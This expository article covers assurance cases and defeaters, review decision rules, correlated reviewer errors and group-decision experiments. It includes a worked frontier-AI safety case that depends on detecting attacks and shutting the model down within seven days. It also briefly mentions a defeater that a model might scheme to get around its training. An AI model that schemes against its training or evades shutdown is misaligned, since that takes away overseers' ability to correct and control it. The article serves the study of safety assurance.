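2. It fails less than once in 10,000 uses.
3. The tests that measured this were sound.
4. The test oracle was sound.

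If someone attaches a defeater to the fourth claim and nobody settles it, that claim becomes unsupported. The third claim relies on the fourth, so it also loses its support, as do the second and the first. Good evidence elsewhere in the tree does not prevent this. An unsupported claim may still be true, and the system may be safe, but the team cannot treat the case as complete.

The default verdict is strict, but it applies only to doubts that someone has recorded. The software treats a step in the argument as sound until somebody attaches a defeater to it, so a step that nobody has examined gets the same mark as one that survived a careful search for defeaters.

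Designating a defeater as a residual risk is another way around the strict default. Once the team has done this and justified it, the software treats the defeater as false, and the claims above it can regain their support. Anyone with the authority to approve residual risks can therefore overrule the objectors. If that person also runs the project, the procedure has the same weakness as a bank whose challengers lack the standing to force changes.

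### The countercase

Most defeaters attack one part of a case, but a countercase is a complete assurance case for the opposite of the main claim, for example that a train is not safe. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest assigning the countercase to a different team, whose viewpoint may produce objections that the first team would not expect. The second team has less to prove, because one strong defeater can be enough to establish its conclusion.

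A team that works alone may build an argument so different from the original that its objections miss the point. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore propose building a countercase by reversing the claims of the existing case. If the original team says that heaters have solved the problem of ice on the brakes, the opposing team begins with the claim that ice can still disable the brakes. It also looks for ways each original claim could be false. But this makes the opposing team somewhat less independent, since a team that starts from the original team's list of hazards may overlook hazards missing from that list. In 2020 Bloomfield and Rushby said they had not yet evaluated how useful countercases are.

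In eliminative argumentation, an older approach, the objections are part of the main argument. The people writing the case try to list every reason the top claim could be false and then refute each one.

### A safety case for a frontier AI model

AI developers and regulators are considering safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to part of a published template for arguing that a model is safe to release because it lacks the ability to do serious harm through cyberattacks. They expanded the template with invented details and probabilities, so their results illustrate the method and are not findings about a real model.

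The top claim is that releasing the model does not pose an unacceptable cyber risk. One branch deals with new kinds of attack, which nobody can test for in advance. It relies on the developer noticing such an attack and switching the model off within seven days, with one day to detect the attack, five to update the safety case and one to take the model offline. A side claim is that these stages follow each other without delay. The case also includes an argument that seven days is soon enough, because no new kind of attack has ever caused more than $1 billion of damage in the week after its detection.

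Barrett and colleagues raise two defeaters. The first is that some new attacks have gone unnoticed for many weeks. The second is that, although the company has tested its emergency shutdown procedure, there is evidence that managers under pressure to keep the model running would not follow it. A successful drill would then be poor evidence of what they would do in a real emergency. Until the company resolves both objections, the seven-day claim and the claim that the model is safe to release are unsupported.

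Barrett and colleagues think the detection objection is quite likely to succeed, and say that the case fails if the doubt it raises is significant and nobody can remove it. To show how the method handles a residual risk, they assume that the remaining doubt is minor and affects only how quickly the company detects an attack. That assumption is generous, because the claim is that the company will detect an attack within a day. Accepting the risk would also mean estimating the harm from a kind of attack that nobody has seen, which they acknowledge is a problem.

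They then calculate how much confidence the seven-day claim deserves, leaving the two defeaters aside.

| Claim | Confidence from the evidence | Confidence in its side claim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company detects every new attack within one day | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| It updates the safety case within five days | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| It takes the model offline within one day | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |

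Multiplying the three products by 0.8, the confidence that there are no delays between stages, gives 0.17. A more cautious method adds the doubts instead. The doubts about the seven inputs are 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, which total 1.5. Since this is more than 1, the confidence guaranteed by this method is zero.

To reach 95% confidence in the seven-day claim, each of the seven inputs would need about 99.3% confidence, because 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. A complete safety case has many more parts, so each would need even higher confidence. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify such confidence in predictions about how managers will behave.

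The multiplication assumes the inputs are independent. If the same capable team handles detection and shutdown, success at one makes success at the other more likely, and the true figure is higher than 0.17. Adding up the doubts gives a valid minimum without this assumption, although Barrett and colleagues list it for both methods.

Both calculations also penalise thoroughness, since each new claim that carries any doubt lowers the total. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves advise using the results only for comparisons, such as deciding where more work would help most. In an interview study that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 of 19 practitioners had a negative view of putting numbers on confidence, and only one had a positive view.

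### Ranking defeaters when time is short

A team with dozens of open defeaters has to choose which to investigate first. Barrett and colleagues would start with any that challenge the logic of the argument, because the rest of the work may depend on it. Next come those that would force large changes to the system or the case, since such changes could make other work obsolete. The team scores the remaining defeaters with the formula

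score = (*w*₁ × probability + *w*₂ × impact) / (*w*₃ × effort).

Probability is the chance that the defeater proves correct, and impact is how much confidence in the claim would rise if the team refuted the defeater. Effort is the work needed to resolve the defeater, on a scale from 0 to 1. The three weights let a team decide what matters most to it.

With all weights set to 1, the detection objection scores (0.75 + 0.08) / 0.6 = 1.38. The shutdown objection scores (0.65 + 0.03) / 0.8 = 0.85, so the team would investigate detection first.

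Impact hardly affects either sum because it is so much smaller than probability. An objection with a probability of 0.90, an impact of 0.001 and an effort of 0.6 would score 1.50 and rank above both, although refuting it would add almost nothing to confidence. Barrett and colleagues notice the imbalance and advise teams to check how much the ranking depends on the weights. More seriously, the score leaves out how much harm would follow if the objection were correct, so a team that uses it should probably examine the most dangerous possibilities separately.

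The ranking only sets the order of work. The team still has to refute, repair or accept every defeater before it can rely on the top claim.

### A taxonomy of defeaters

Gohar and colleagues' 2025 taxonomy is meant to help people find objections they might otherwise miss. The team searched papers from 2004 to 2024 for published safety arguments that came with defeaters. Such arguments are scarce, and the final set contained six, from ten papers, including some of the team's own work on small drones. Two of the researchers independently sorted the defeaters by theme and then agreed on seven categories:

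| Category | Example of a defeater |
|---|---|
| Logical fallacies | The drone worked on the ground, so the authors assume it will work in the air |
| Context | The wind is stronger than expected and drains the battery |
| Validity of evidence | The wind tests left out turbulence |
| Requirements | Nobody required a check of the communications system |
| Structure | The transmitter has no backup |
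| Adversaries | Someone jams the signal on purpose |
| Uncertainty | Faulty sensor data hides an obstacle |

The researchers tried the categories on an assurance case they were developing for a system that authorises drone flights. This shows that they can use the categories themselves, but it is a weak test of whether the categories suit other industries, because the researchers had also used their own drone arguments to build the taxonomy. They left user studies for later and warned that fixed categories could make reviewers less imaginative. An experiment could give two groups the same flawed case, provide the taxonomy to only one group, and compare what they find.

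### Defeater Cards

Once someone has found a defeater, other people need to understand it, sometimes years later. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) propose a standard form for recording defeaters. They reviewed 46 papers and drew up 16 criteria for a good record, which should state, for example, who raised the objection, what it assumes and what risk remains after the repair. The card arranges this information under the questions what, why, who, when, where and how.

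The researchers filled in cards for two very different systems, a drone and a molecular program that uses strands of DNA to carry out logical steps. The drone combines radar, a camera and radio signals from other aircraft to avoid collisions. Its safety case assumed that using several sensors made detection more reliable. According to its card, combining badly calibrated sensors can make their shared errors worse. Correlated errors among reviewers pose the same danger.

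The card also makes it easier to criticise the proposed repair, which stops the camera from pointing too close to the sun. That should help with glare, but the card lists radar clutter and partly hidden objects as other causes of the problem. It marks the defeater as open and records some remaining risk of missing an aircraft.

The team has published 12 more cards from seven systems. It has not yet run a user study, so no one has measured whether cards help reviewers find more faults or just give them more to fill in.

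### Defeaters written by language models

Writing objections takes a lot of work, so researchers have tried using language models to do some of it. The published tests described below used models that are now several generations old, so their results are more useful as history than as a guide to what current models can do.

In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases*, Khakzad Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues (January 2024) put 22 questions about eliminative argumentation to OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Some were about its rules, and others asked for short examples, such as a claim with a rebutting defeater. Two experts rated each answer from 1 (totally correct) to 5 (incorrect), and the average was 1.40. The model did best on the structure of the notation (1.125) and worst on the meaning of its parts (1.78). Khakzad Shahandashti and colleagues compared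 the overall result to an A grade, but it mostly shows that the model had learned the notation. They left the search for defeaters in real assurance cases to a later phase.

*CoDefeater* (2024), an earlier paper from Gohar's team, took up that task in two case studies. In 2025, Gohar and colleagues reviewed this and a similar project. They called the approach promising but said it covered a limited range of defeaters and still depended on human judgement. They also warned that models make things up. Under a strict default, hundreds of invented objections could hold up a sound system.

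Barrett and colleagues instead used a language model to estimate how likely each defeater is to be correct. They ran 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, another OpenAI model, and told each to play an expert such as an economist or a policy analyst. The copies gave estimates in up to five rounds and saw a summary of the others' answers between rounds. Of eight defeaters from the cyber template, they rated seven between 62% and 73% likely to be correct. They gave 19% to the eighth, that a model might scheme to get around its training.

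When Barrett and colleagues repeated the whole process ten times, the estimates had a standard deviation of only 4 to 7 percentage points. They count this consistency as an advantage, but copies of one model that see each other's answers are prone to correlated errors and could agree closely on a wrong number. They also tried the method on 100 questions about public events and judged its probabilities more reliable than those of the forecasting website Metaculus. This is some evidence that the method can forecast events, but assessing an objection to a safety argument is a different task.

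### Knowing when to stop

Rushby's *Indefeasible Assurance* counts a justification as good when nobody can imagine new information that would change the verdict. How demanding this standard is depends on the reviewer's imagination and effort. Bloomfield and colleagues say that their 2024 rules for handling objections, or "defeaters", do not cover how to search for them systematically, so a team can search poorly and still follow the rules perfectly.

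Authors can add a side claim that they have found every important doubt, but someone can doubt that too. In one of their own examples, Bloomfield and Rushby found two doubts about a calculation but were not sure they had found them all, so they added a third entry called "other doubts". Gohar and colleagues' taxonomy similarly includes the possibility that some unforeseen phenomenon will confuse a drone's sensors. This is a fair warning, but no investigation could refute it, so a team that treated it as an ordinary defeater would never finish.

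Two teams that search separately can roughly estimate how many defeaters remain unfound. Suppose one finds 20 defeaters, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's defeaters, so if it was equally likely to find any defeater, it found about half of them all, which puts the total at about 30. Together the teams have found 25, so about five remain. The estimate will be too low if both teams tend to find the same obvious problems and miss the same obscure ones. Even so, it gives managers a better basis than a deadline for deciding when to stop searching.

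### Objections that are easy to answer

Authors who write their own objections can choose ones they know how to answer. Gohar and colleagues call this defeater hacking and say that their cards do not prevent it. The temptation grows if managers judge a case by the share of doubts it has resolved. A team that lists and answers five easy objections scores 100%, while a team that lists 20 hard ones and answers 18 scores 90%, even though it did more to test the system.

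Barrett and colleagues leave open whether refuting a defeater should raise confidence in a case or only restore it to its earlier level. It seems reasonable for confidence to rise when the objection had a real chance of succeeding. But if every refutation raises confidence, authors can increase it by inventing weak objections.

Barrett and colleagues recommend that a case's authors look for objections first, followed by colleagues who did not work on the case and then by third parties such as government agencies or independent researchers. They compare this to a trial, in which the biases of the prosecution and the defence largely cancel out. But a trial has a judge who belongs to neither side, and both lawyers can see the evidence. A reviewer with two weeks and limited access to an AI model is at a disadvantage against a developer who has worked on it for a year. The developer also acts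 as both defence and judge if it decides which objections to accept as residual risks.

### Evidence from accidents

The support for using defeaters comes mainly from worked examples and practitioners' experience. In one case that Barrett and colleagues cite, outside reviewers found that a missile defence system could launch by accident. Someone involved credited this partly to the reviewers' lack of a strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe. The case shows that outside challenge can uncover a serious fault, but not how often it does or whether a good ordinary review would have found the same one.

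Measuring how searching for defeaters affects accident rates would be difficult because serious accidents are rare. Suppose a type of system has one per 1,000 years of operation, and the search halves that rate. Researchers would expect 15 accidents in 30,000 years of operation with the search and 30 in 30,000 years without it. That difference is only a little more than two standard errors, and companies that adopt the method may also be more careful in other ways.

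Researchers could test defeaters without waiting for an accident by planting faults in assurance cases and giving the cases to several teams, some using defeaters and others reviewing in their usual way. They could then count the faults each team found and the sound steps it wrongly rejected.

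## When refutation should beat pooled judgement, in theory

Probability theory predicts how the number of reviewers and the rule for combining their verdicts affect a review's rates of false passes and false rejections. It predicts that pooling everyone's judgement works better under some conditions, and that letting a single objector stop a claim works better under others.

### Condorcet's case for majorities

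In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, argued that a majority can be far more accurate than its members. Suppose each judge has the same better-than-even chance of being right about a claim, and the judges' errors are independent. The accuracy of a majority vote then rises towards 100% as the group grows. If each judge is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time with three judges, 90% with nine, and 98% with 25.

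Average accuracy of 70% is not enough if the judges do badly on false claims. If 70% of claims are true, judges who approve everything are right 70% of the time, but they never catch a false one, however many of them there are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) therefore gives a stricter version of the theorem, in which judges must beat chance on true claims and on false ones separately.

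Reviewers often fail that condition, because a competent person can miss a well-hidden fault more often than not. Adding reviewers then makes a majority vote less likely to find the fault. If each reviewer has a 30% chance of finding it, a majority of three will find it only 22% of the time, and a majority of nine only 10%.

### What discussion adds

Discussion can produce a conclusion that nobody held beforehand, whereas voting only counts existing opinions. Suppose one reviewer of the benchmark report knows that the company collected training data until June, and another knows that the answers appeared online in May. Neither fact is worrying alone, so both reviewers would vote to accept the claim. If they talk, they will realise that the model may have trained on the answers. Refuters who work separately could also miss this, so the chance to combine what reviewers know is the best theoretical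 argument for collaborative review.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes discussion as a way of sharing sources, so a group gains most when its members start with different knowledge. It suggests that discussion usually makes people more accurate, but notes that groups can also spread misleading evidence or follow a bad leader, and that social pressure may keep doubters quiet.

Whether discussion is worthwhile depends on how much people learn from it. Three independent judges who are each right 60% of the time reach 65% by majority vote. If they instead discuss the claim and settle on a shared verdict, they do better only if that verdict is right more than 65% of the time. The discussion might teach them enough to be right 75% of the time, but if they all adopted the first speaker's opinion, they would be right only 60% of the time. They could also share their facts and then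 vote in secret, which keeps the votes from influencing each other.

### How correlation shrinks a panel

Even judges who work separately can have correlated errors, and a formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If *N* judges each make an estimate, and the errors of any two judges have correlation *r*, the panel is worth

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)

independent judges. The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each estimate has error variance *v*, the average of *N* correlated estimates has variance *v*(1 + (*N* − 1)*r*) / *N*, while the average of *M* independent ones has variance *v* / *M*. Setting the two equal and solving for *M* gives the formula.

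Ten judges with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8 independent judges. A hundred are worth 1.98, and the limit for any panel with that correlation is 1/*r*, or 2. With a correlation of 0.1, ten judges are worth 5.3 and the limit is 10. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) found more generally that the value of each further source can fall very quickly when the sources are dependent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine AI judges and found them worth about two independent judges.

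The formula assumes that every pair of judges has the same correlation, and it describes averages, not majority votes. Suppose the evidence is helpful in five cases out of six, when each judge is right 80% of the time, and misleading in the sixth, when each is right only 20% of the time. Each judge is then right 70% of the time overall, but a majority of nine is right 82% of the time, compared with 90% if the judges were independent. The correlation is about 0.24, so by the formula the nine are worth about three independent judges, whose majority would be right 78% of the time, which is close to 82% but not exact.

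This panel cannot do better than 83%, however many judges join it, because a large majority will be wrong whenever the evidence is misleading. In the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "the group cannot beat the facts". Dietrich and List's *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* argues that courtroom juries and many expert panels are in this position.

Getting past that ceiling requires new evidence. A refuter who writes stricter tests for the benchmark adds information, while another panel member who reads the same report adds only an interpretation. This is probably the strongest theoretical reason to prefer refuters, but it applies only to those who investigate. A devil's advocate who argues from the report alone faces the same ceiling as the panel.

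### Programs that fail together

Software engineers have tested whether people who work separately make independent errors. In N-version programming, several people write the same program from one specification. A computer runs all the versions on the same input and uses the answer that most of them give. The idea dates from 1978, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), and people have begun experimenting with it again because AI has made programs much cheaper to write.

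The method promises high reliability only if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, write 27 programs, each of which had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the project with each other. Once a program had passed 200 random tests, they ran it on a million more and compared its answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

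Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 127 or so expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two of those tests, eight programs failed.

Using programs from two universities did not prevent shared failures. One of the Virginia programs failed 323 tests, and a program from Irvine also failed all of them. The correlation between their failures was about 0.59. Many other pairs never failed together, so an average correlation would hide much of the variation between pairs.

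Some of the shared faults came from the same misunderstanding. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not at the programs' limited precision. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot one of the two possible arrangements. Knight and Leveson also asked the programmers which parts of the problem were hardest, and the answers were surprisingly similar.

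About half of the faults affected more than one program. Some parts of a problem may be difficult for everyone. Ordinary testing may also remove individual slips and leave common misconceptions behind. If the same happens in reviews, the faults that survive one review will tend to be those that most reviewers miss, and a second group of similar people will find fewer of them than we would expect from its past record.

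The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had less than a year of work experience outside their degrees. Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, not that it is useless. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it.

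Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, for the most critical software, no experiment could justify the assumption that programs fail independently. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 uses and their failures are independent, they fail together once in 10 billion uses. Confirming such a low rate would take tens of billions of tests.

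### One objection or a majority

Suppose three refuters examine a claim separately. Each has a 50% chance of finding the fault in a false claim and a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a true one. Assume for now that their findings are independent.

If one objection is enough to reject the claim, a false claim passes only when all three refuters miss the fault. The chance of that is 0.5³, or 12.5%. A true claim passes only when none of them objects, and the chance of that is 0.9³, or 72.9%. The other 27.1% of true claims are wrongly rejected.

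If rejection takes a majority, at least two refuters have to object. Half of the false claims still pass, the same as with one refuter. But true claims are rarely rejected, because at least two refuters have to be wrong about the same claim. The rate of false rejections is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%.

Now suppose 700 of 1,000 claims are true. Under the one-objection rule, about 510 true claims and 38 false ones survive, so 93% of the survivors are true. Under majority rule, 680 true claims and 150 false ones survive, and 82% are true.

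If the refuters are fully correlated, they always reach the same verdict, and three are no better than one under either rule.

| Refuters and rule | False passes | False rejections | Accepted claims that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent, one objection suffices | 12.5% | 27.1% | 93% |
| Three independent, majority | 50% | 2.8% | 82% |
| Three fully correlated, either rule | 50% | 10% | 81% |

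Correlation between the refuters' verdicts removes nearly all of the one-objection rule's advantage in accuracy, although it also reduces rejections of true claims. In an intermediate case, where the three refuters reach identical verdicts on half of the claims and independent verdicts on the other half, the rule accepts 31% of false claims, and 86% of the claims it accepts are true.

These differences come from the decision rule, not the task of refuting. A panel of graders could let any one member block a claim, and refuters could decide by vote. Asking reviewers to refute a claim also helps if it makes them more likely to find faults. If it raised each reviewer's chance of finding a fault from 50% to 60%, false passes would fall from 12.5% to 6.4% under the one-objection rule, and from 50% to 35% under majority rule.

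### Which mistake costs more

For every 1,000 claims, the one-objection rule lets through about 113 fewer false claims than majority rule but rejects about 170 more true ones. It is therefore better if a false pass does more than about 1.5 times as much harm as a false rejection. Accepting a false claim about a reactor's shutdown system could kill people, while rejecting a true one might mean months of extra testing, so one objection should be enough to reject such a claim. For a small change to a website that the owner can reverse within an hour, majority rule is probably better.

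The threshold also depends on the share of claims that are true. If 95% are true, reviewers have few false claims to catch and many true ones they could wrongly reject, so a false pass must be about 12 times as harmful as a false rejection before the one-objection rule is better. An organisation that receives mostly sound claims may therefore reasonably prefer a majority rule, unless passing a false claim would do great harm.

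### Why objections need checking

Of the 452 claims that the one-objection rule rejects, 190 are true. Adding refuters makes the rule reject more true claims. With ten independent refuters, it would let through only 0.1% of false claims but reject 65% of true ones.

Checking each objection before it counts can prevent most of these false rejections. Suppose a checker dismisses 80% of mistaken objections and 5% of valid ones. With three refuters, false passes rise slightly, from 12.5% to 14.5%, but false rejections fall from 27.1% to 5.9%, and 94% of the surviving claims are true. But the checker has to review about 660 objections for every 1,000 claims.

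A group can be good at checking reported faults even if its members are poor at finding them, because recognising a fault is often easier than finding one. A reviewer who would notice a missing brake test half the time might recognise it 90% of the time once someone points it out. If three such reviewers judge independently, their majority will recognise it 97% of the time. Checking therefore meets Condorcet's condition, which the original search did not, provided the reviewers also recognise mistaken objections more often than not.

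Refuters could therefore search separately and pass their objections to a panel to decide on. The panel should not consist of people who share the claimant's assumptions, since they may dismiss the objections that matter. It also should not drop an objection merely because only one refuter raised it, as the other two may have missed the fault.

### Why a refuter might stay quiet

A refuter who cares only about reaching the right verdict can have a reason to withhold an objection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains a similar problem in juries. A juror's vote changes a majority verdict only if the others are evenly split, so she may consider what she could infer about the case from that split, and vote against her own opinion as a result.

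Under the one-objection rule, a refuter's objection changes the verdict only if the other two have found nothing. With the figures above, and 70% of claims true, a claim that one refuter objects to has a 68% chance of being false. If the other two found nothing, the chance falls to 40%. A refuter who thinks this through may decide the claim is probably true and withhold the objection. If all three do so, the rule no longer catches the extra faults that justified it.

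This reasoning fails if everyone follows it, because it assumes the other refuters report honestly. Many people also want to say what they think. A simple precaution is to ask refuters to report everything they find and have someone else decide the verdict.

### The cost of a neutral investigator

A refuter's chance of finding a fault depends on effort, which an employer often cannot observe. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) show in *Advocates* why hiring two opponents can be cheaper than hiring one neutral investigator. In their basic model, the employer can base pay only on the final decision.

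In a simplified example, an organisation can accept a claim, reject it or ask for more work. It accepts the claim if it has evidence only in favour, rejects it if it has evidence only against, and otherwise asks for more work. Looking for either kind of evidence costs $1,000 of effort and succeeds 30% of the time.

Suppose the organisation hires one investigator and pays a bonus whenever the organisation accepts or rejects the claim. An investigator who searches for only one kind of evidence has a 30% chance of earning the bonus. Searching for both raises the chance only to 42%, because evidence on both sides leads to a request for more work. The extra 12 percentage points are worth the second search's $1,000 of effort only if the bonus is at least $8,333. At that bonus, the organisation expects to pay $3,500 for $2,000 of effort.

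The organisation could instead hire two advocates, paying one a bonus if it accepts the claim and the other a bonus if it rejects the claim. An advocate who searches earns the bonus if their own search succeeds and the opponent's fails, which happens 21% of the time. A bonus of $4,762 is enough to cover the effort, so the organisation expects to pay $2,000 in total. If each search succeeded 60% of the time, no bonus could persuade the neutral investigator to do both searches, because the second would lower the chance of payment from 60% to 48%.

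The saving in this example depends on paying for decisions. If the organisation can pay for each confirmed piece of evidence instead, findings on opposite sides no longer cancel, and one investigator has a reason to look for both. Opposed advocates may still have an advantage. *Partisan Advocates*, a paper in the *Bulletin of Economic Research*, finds that partisan agents cost less than impartial ones even under contracts that pay for information, presumably because people who already want one side to win need less pay to work for it. This is an economic argument for using authentic dissenters rather than devil's advocates.

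### When advocates withhold evidence

Advocates have a motive to hide whatever hurts their case. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied when a decision-maker can still learn the truth from people who choose which verifiable evidence to show.

Sometimes readers' scepticism is enough to make companies publish all their results. In the benchmark example, a reader who knows that the company ran its model five times can assume that the four unpublished runs went badly. A company whose other scores were respectable then does better by publishing them all, which makes any company that still publishes only one look even worse.

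This pressure disappears if the reader does not know about the other runs or does not think to ask. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition between interested parties generally does not make up for this, but it can if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Two AI companies that check each other's benchmark scores would each gladly expose a run the other had hand-picked, but neither would have a reason to mention a faulty test that raised both their scores.

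Refuters can be selective too. One whose pay depends on defeating the benchmark claim might report that 30 repairs failed the stricter tests and leave out that some of those tests were wrong. Hiring the same refuter repeatedly makes this less likely. In *A Theory of Advocates*, a decision-maker who faces the same problem several times learns how accurate an advocate's advice is, which gives the advocate less reason to distort it. An organisation that hires a refuter once gets less of this protection and has to check the evidence itself.

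The decision-maker's task is harder still if parties can fake evidence. In *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties*, Sanchirico studies legal penalties based on evidence that is easier or harder to produce depending on how the party behaved. Such evidence can be useful even if parties can fake it. A company that ran its model five times can easily hand over complete records of the runs, while one that did not would have to invent convincing records.

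Evidence may also cost one side more than the other. Brocas, Carrillo and Palfrey, in *Information Gatekeepers*, modelled two adversaries who pay to gather evidence that everyone can see. When evidence becomes more expensive for one side, that side gathers less and the other gathers more. People in a laboratory experiment behaved much as the model predicted, with mistakes in about 15% of cases. So even if neither side hides anything, a company that can test its own AI model cheaply will probably supply most of the evidence, and an outside refuter who has to pay for every test will supply little. Giving the refuter free access to the AI model would reduce that imbalance.

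## Experiments on group agreement and assigned critics

Psychologists have studied how correlated errors arise, usually by giving a small group a problem, varying what its members know or believe beforehand, and recording what the group decides. Psychologists and management researchers have also tested a popular remedy, appointing one member as the group's critic.

### Yielding to a unanimous majority

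In the early 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked groups of students which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The students answered aloud in turn. All but one were working for Asch, and on most rounds they gave the same wrong answer. The real participants went along with it about a third of the time, although people who judged the lines alone made almost no mistakes. About a quarter of the participants never gave in.

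Participants yielded much less when they could write their answers privately, or when one other person broke the unanimity. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist who studies dissent, stresses the second result in an interview with Schlitz, *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*. She says that a majority's power lies in its unanimity and that even a challenger who is wrong frees others to disagree. A reviewer who attacks the benchmark claim for a bad reason may make it easier for a colleague to raise a valid objection.

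Nemeth also told Schlitz that a jury's final verdict matches the majority on its first ballot almost 90% of the time. This is weaker evidence of social pressure than Asch's result, because the evidence that convinced most jurors before the discussion may have convinced the rest during it. Asch could rule out this explanation because his majorities were plainly wrong and gave no reasons.

### Discussing what everyone already knows

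People who speak freely can still agree on the wrong answer. In 1985 Garold Stasser and William Titus gave groups of four a type of problem psychologists now call a hidden profile. All the members know some facts in common, and each also knows a few that nobody else does. The shared facts make a poor option look good, and only the complete set shows which option is best. When Stasser and Titus gave every member all the facts, 83% of groups chose the best option. When they divided the facts up, only 18% did, although the members of each group still had all the facts between them.

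*How to Improve Decision Making in Small Groups* (Klocke, 2007) describes how a group can discuss shared facts more than unshared ones even if no member is prejudiced. If each of three members has a 30% chance of remembering and mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to only one of them has a 30% chance of coming up. A fact known to all three has a 66% chance (1 − 0.7³), because it is left out only if all three fail to mention it. Members of audit teams often examine different parts of a company, so they discuss the risk of fraud under similar conditions.

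A group may give a fact too little weight even after someone mentions it. In the experiments that Klocke reviews, people rated shared facts as more accurate and more important than facts that only one person knew, partly because someone else could confirm them. They also tended to trust information that supported their first opinion.

*Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) tested whether disagreement helps groups make better decisions. Groups of three students acted as a committee hiring an airline pilot. The best of the four candidates had seven good points and three bad ones, and each of the others had four good and six bad. But each student received only six of the ten facts about each candidate. These showed three good points and three bad ones for the best candidate, and four good and two bad for each of the others, so the best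 candidate looked worse than the rest. In trial runs, 87% of people with all the facts picked the best candidate, compared with 11% of people with a partial set.

The experimenters asked each student for a first choice, then formed some groups whose members agreed and others whose members disagreed. In a few other groups, everyone received all the facts.

| Members' information and first choices | Groups that chose the best candidate |
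|---|---|
| Everyone had all the facts | 19 of 19 (100%) |
| Facts divided, all preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Facts divided, members disagreed and none was right | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Facts divided, members disagreed and one was right | 26 of 42 (62%) |

Disagreement improved results by 19 percentage points even when everyone started out wrong, though the small number of groups leaves a wide 95% confidence interval, from about 3 to 35 points. Having a member who was right added another 36 points. Some of this second gain may reflect ability, because the experimenters could not randomly assign students to prefer the best candidate, and those who did prefer that candidate may have been better at the task.

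Groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71% of the facts, while groups that agreed talked for 15 minutes and mentioned 54%. In one of the agreeing groups, members told each other their choices, found that they matched, and finished without mentioning any facts.

Stasser and Titus looked for the same benefit and did not find it. In their study, 12% of groups succeeded when members received facts favouring different options, compared with 24% when everyone's facts favoured the same one. But they tried to create disagreement by handing out different facts, which only partly worked. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues ran a better test because they assigned people to groups based on the preferences they had stated.

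Hidden profiles are a hard test of collaborative review because the experimenter arranges for first impressions to mislead. They don't show how often first impressions mislead real reviewers. The pilot committee also had to work from memory, whereas real reviewers can circulate their documents. But discussion can also help most in these cases, because if the members' first opinions are already right, a vote would do just as well and take less time.

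Teaching groups about these problems seems to do little to improve their decisions. Klocke demonstrated the problems through group exercises and explained how to avoid them. The trained groups discussed more facts and leaned less towards their first preferences, but their decisions were no better. Other researchers have had more success by telling groups which member is the expert on what, or by having them rank every option instead of choosing one. Klocke also cites an experiment in which simply learning the other members' preferences made people's decisions worse, which is a good reason for reviewers to exchange facts before they reveal their verdicts.

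### Looking for support

Groups whose members agree also tend to choose reading that supports their view. In the standard experiment, a group makes a preliminary decision and then receives a list of articles, each with a one-line summary showing which side it takes. The members decide together which articles to read. Schulz‐Hardt, Frey and Lüthgens found in 2000 that groups preferred articles on their own side, and that this preference was stronger when more members had chosen that side beforehand. They got the same result with managers.

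Discussion affected how the groups searched. Groups that agreed from the start searched more one-sidedly than their members' individual requests would have predicted, while groups with a real split searched less so.

Kerschreiter, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2008), in *Biased Information Search in Homogeneous Groups*, measured how much groups of three whose members agreed favoured information supporting their decision. They asked 44 groups of trainee sergeants at a German naval college whether the country should have a professional army, and offered them five articles on each side. The average group requested 2.3 articles that supported its decision and 0.9 that opposed it. For 41 groups of students who discussed shortening their own education by a year, the averages were 2.2 supporting articles and 1.5 opposing ones.

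They also varied what the groups expected to do next. Half expected to write an essay justifying their decision. The other half expected a written debate in which they would have to answer objections, which gave them a good reason to read the other side. A further experiment with 32 groups also raised or lowered the groups' confidence by having members list reasons why they were or were not qualified to decide.

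The moderately confident groups adapted their requests to the task they expected. Those expecting to write an essay asked for 2.1 more supporting articles than opposing ones, while those expecting a debate asked for slightly more opposing ones. This difference is large, about 1.5 standard deviations, but it comes from only eight groups in each condition. The highly confident groups asked for about two more supporting articles than opposing ones whichever task they expected.

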